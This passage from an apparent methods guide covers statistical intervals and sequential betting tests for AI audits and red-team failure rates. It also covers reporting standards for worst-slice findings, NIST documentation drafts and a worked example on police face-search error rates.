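Part of the extra width is needed to keep the interval valid however long testing continues, which few audits require. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) derive narrower large-sample intervals that are valid only between a minimum and a maximum number of cases. If the auditor will stop between 100 and 1,000 cases, the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. In the example, it runs from roughly 10% to 26%.

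For probes that a red team chose adaptively, a confidence sequence can still cover a more modest quantity. Before each probe, the failure has some probability given everything that has happened so far. Howard and colleagues bound the running average of these probabilities without assuming that the cases are independent or that the failure rate is constant. Adapted to pass/fail results, their simplest formula gives

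observed rate ± 0.85 × √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)] / t}

For 36 failures in 200 probes, the interval is 3.7% to 32.3%. It is wide partly because the formula allows for the largest variance pass/fail data can have. The interval describes the average probe this team sent, which may be very different from the average input in any slice.

### Comparing groups as the data come in

Betting also works for audits that compare groups fixed in advance. In Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, the auditor receives one decision from each of two groups at a time. If Y⁰ and Y¹ are the two results, coded as 1 or 0, the multiplier is

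1 + λ × (Y⁰ − Y¹)

The auditor sets λ, the size and direction of the bet, from earlier results. If the groups have the same true rate, the difference averages zero and the multiplier averages 1. If λ is 0.5, a pair in which only the first group's case fails multiplies the score by 1.5, the opposite result halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight pairs in a row in which only the first group's case fails would take the score past 20.

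The method can allow a tolerated gap and correct for oversampling. If the auditor knows each person's chance of being sampled, the method gives less weight to results from overrepresented people. The auditor may change the sampling plan in response to earlier results. Very uneven weights require smaller bets, which slow the test. For more than two groups, the auditor compares neighbouring groups on the list and multiplies the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 groups there are 39 comparisons, so the threshold rises from 20 to 39 × 20 = 780. A rejection shows that the groups aren't all equal, but not which is worst.

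Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests repeated on each new batch, using data on loans, the US census and health insurance. The ordinary tests produced far too many false positives when they weren't corrected for repetition. When the correction halved the error allowance for each new batch, they usually needed more data than betting to detect a real gap. Betting also stayed within its error allowance when the model changed partway through the audit, while the corrected tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

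Some similar sequential audits lack this guarantee. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) also update a likelihood ratio after every query and stop at a threshold, but they choose the best-fitting rates after seeing the results, whereas a bettor has to commit beforehand. So they treat their thresholds as practical decision limits and don't claim an exact error rate. When the true gap was close to the permitted gap, their audits often ended without a verdict.

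*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a tool designed to reduce the number of queries an audit needs. BAFA estimates how much better a system ranks inputs for one group than for another, for example when it scores comments for toxicity. It trains small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, pushing one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and another towards the smallest. It then queries the inputs on which these two models disagree most. On a deliberately biased toxicity filter, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for sampling evenly across groups. On GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, BAFA needed 340 queries and even sampling needed 1,748.

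Those counts show how quickly the estimates approached a gap that the researchers already knew. A real auditor has to use BAFA's own interval to decide when to stop. That interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the toxicity filter but less often for GPT-4.1 mini. Hartmann and colleagues say that when the small models differ in design from the audited one, the interval is a practical indicator of uncertainty but doesn't guarantee coverage.

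## Writing the finding up and checking someone else's

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between descriptive claims about the tested cases, inferential claims about a wider population, and evaluative claims such as "this system is less safe". "The system failed on 36 of 200 Tamil questions" is descriptive, so it needs no correction for how the auditor found the slice. A failure rate for untested questions is inferential and does need that correction. An evaluative claim also depends on whether that rate is a sensible measure of harm, which a confidence interval can't show.

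### Matching the claim to the audit

| Situation | Method | Claim allowed | Claim not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, one slice clearly worst | Conditional interval | This slice's failure rate is 12% to 24% (variant B) | No group outside the list does worse |
| Fixed list, close rivals | Bonferroni over the whole list | This slice's failure rate is 10% to 28% (variant A) | This slice is the worst |
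| Slice built from the errors | Written rule, then fresh cases that fit it | The failure rate among cases that fit the rule | The failure rate in the tool's own set of cases, presented as the rate for everything that fits the description |
| Search that nobody recorded | Confirmation sample | The rate in the confirmation sample, with an ordinary interval | An interval computed from the search data |
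| Live red team that can retest | Frozen finding and new cases from a generator | The failure rate for the generator's questions | The failure rate that users will encounter |
| Live red team that can't retest | Published transcripts and search log | The system can fail this way, and did in 9 of 12 attempts | A failure rate for anything beyond those attempts |

If an auditor looks at the runner-up and then picks whichever interval in the first two rows is narrower, that choice is another selection, and neither interval's guarantee accounts for it. An auditor who can't predict how close the results will be can commit to the hybrid interval beforehand, though its coverage is only unconditional.

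A red team in the last row can claim a little more if it also ran a valid betting test, which can show that at least one of the slices it tested breaks a limit.

The report also has to state whether its estimate is of the named slice's rate or of the highest rate of any slice. If another slice is truly worse, an estimate corrected to be right for the named slice will be too low for the highest rate. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no correction was best for every purpose.

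### What the report has to contain

1. Every slice the auditor searched, or the search log if there was no list.
2. Every metric the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing unusual.
3. The selection rule, with the minimum slice size, the treatment of ties and the date when the auditor fixed it.
4. The slice's size and its number of failures, as whole numbers.
5. The unit behind those numbers, such as prompts, responses, people or campaigns, and how many cases share a template.
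6. What the "95%" refers to, in words.
7. The counts for the slices that the auditor didn't select.

Readers need the last item, the runner-up's count, to tell variant A from variant B, though auditors may be inclined to leave it out because it looks like clutter.

A report can cover much of this briefly. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) lists the tests that share its false discovery rate correction. It then labels other analyses as exploratory, such as separate models for individual benchmarks, and gives their uncorrected p-values. Readers can treat the exploratory results as leads to follow up. The distinction is useful only if the researchers made it before seeing the results.

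Kaur proposes a 22-field template for red-team exercises that found no harmful output, completed once for each harm category and model. Several fields matter just as much when the team did find harmful output. The team states its trial unit, the number of trials and failures in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation within clusters. If clustering matters, the team reports a second interval that allows for it alongside the exact one.

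Another field records the strongest claim the design supports, which depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. This result cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of more than ten. It changes the odds of a 0.01% rate against a 0.005% rate by less than 3%, so a team trying to tell those two rates apart can claim only that the rate is probably below 0.57%.

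The template has no field for the number of categories searched or for the rule used to pick the headline result. Completing it for every category would record the unselected results, but an auditor reporting a worst slice should still add both fields.

Current practice may be far from this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. This was the Claude 2 figure of 4 prompts in 328, whose unit is ambiguous. None of the nine described how the cases depended on one another. The newest disclosure dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't show whether later ones are better.

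### What official guidance asks for

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on draft guidance that includes a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) summarises a statistical guide that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, so evaluators should say which they mean. Neither notice mentions how to put an interval around a result picked for being extreme.

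*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, sets out a default template for describing a model. The template recommends including evaluation results, but makes confidence intervals and results for separate groups optional. It has no field for how many groups the evaluators searched or how they chose which to highlight. However, under the draft, anyone can write a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory for those who adopt it. An industry body or a large buyer could use a profile to require the seven items above.

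The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, to work on evaluation methods. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests and excludes both red-teaming and the interpretation of results. It asks evaluators who refine their prompts or grading rules between runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An audit could keep its search log in the same way. A developer could follow both July documents, however, and still publish an uncorrected interval for the worst slice.

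### Two findings, written badly and well

The first pair of statements describes variant A, assuming the worst slice is questions in Tamil. The second pair describes the medical assistant that recommended unsafe doses.

| Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|
| Tamil speakers are the group the system serves worst. It fails on 18% of their questions (95% confidence interval 12.7% to 23.3%). | The auditors tested 40 slices, listed in advance, for harmful answers only, with 200 independent prompts per slice and one response per prompt. They highlight Tamil questions because this slice had the most failures, 36 of 200 (18%). The next slice had 34. The interval for Tamil, corrected for all 40 slices, is 10.3% to 28.1%. In at least 95% of repeated audits, all 40 such intervals would contain the true rates. The results don't show that Tamil is the worst slice, or whether its rate exceeds the 15% limit. The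 appendix gives all 40 counts. |
| The assistant gives nurses unsafe doses 75% of the time (9 of 12 attempts, 95% confidence interval 42.8% to 94.5%). | After a two-week search, the red team froze one finding and chose it as the headline before retesting. It then drew 200 questions at random from a generator of Tamil dosage questions by people who say they are nurses. One fixed version of the assistant gave unsafe answers to 58 of them (29%). The 95% interval is 22.8% to 35.8%, from a method that is right in at least 95% of repeated samples from this generator. It doesn't estimate how often real nurses receive unsafe answers. The 12 attempts from the search are not in the count. The appendix contains the search log, the generator and the grading rule. |

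The faulty statement about Tamil gives the right failure rate, but its interval isn't adjusted for the search, and a lead of two failures can't show which group the system serves worst. The team chose the finding about nurses because of its 12 attempts, so the very wide interval in that faulty statement may look more cautious than it is.

### Checking a published audit

If a published audit gives only an ordinary interval for its worst slice, a reader can estimate how much the search matters.

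1. Count the results that the auditors could have highlighted. If they also chose among metrics or settings, multiply the number of groups by the number of those.
2. Find the runner-up and compare the gap with its standard error, √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]. A gap of less than two standard errors leaves the order of the two slices in doubt. The gap is 0.3 standard errors in variant A and only 1.7 in variant B.
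3. Take half the width of the published interval and multiply it by the factor in the table below. If the audit gives only counts, half the width is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

| Results the auditors could have highlighted | Factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 |

In the running example, this reproduces the Bonferroni interval of 9.2% to 26.8%. With fewer than about ten failures, the reader should use the exact method instead. Widening the interval can't correct for clustered cases, a biased judge or a slice built from the errors.

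In the National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of British police face-search software, for example, the false match rate for Black women was 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives an ordinary interval of 4.8% to 15.0%. Allowing for all six combinations of gender and ethnicity widens the interval by a factor of 1.35, to between 3.0% and 16.8%. The laboratory also looked at age groups and other match thresholds, so a sceptical reader might allow for 60 possible results instead of six, which gives 1.2% to 18.6%.

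Even this lower end is far above the 0.04% that the laboratory's report gives for white people, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The search is therefore unlikely to explain that difference. We can be less sure that Black women really have the highest rate of the six groups. Their rate is 4.6 points above that of Asian men, the next highest group. If both groups provided the same amount of evidence, the standard error of that gap is a little over 3 points, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

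According to the same news story, the Home Office, which commissioned the test, has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That could mean the groups' error rates are similar, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The old software's standard error for Black women is equivalent to that from about 132 independent searches. If the new algorithm made no false matches in 132 independent searches, the 95% upper bound on its rate would still be 2.2%, more than 50 times the old software's rate for white people. To judge the Home Office's statement, a reader would need the counts and an upper bound for every group.
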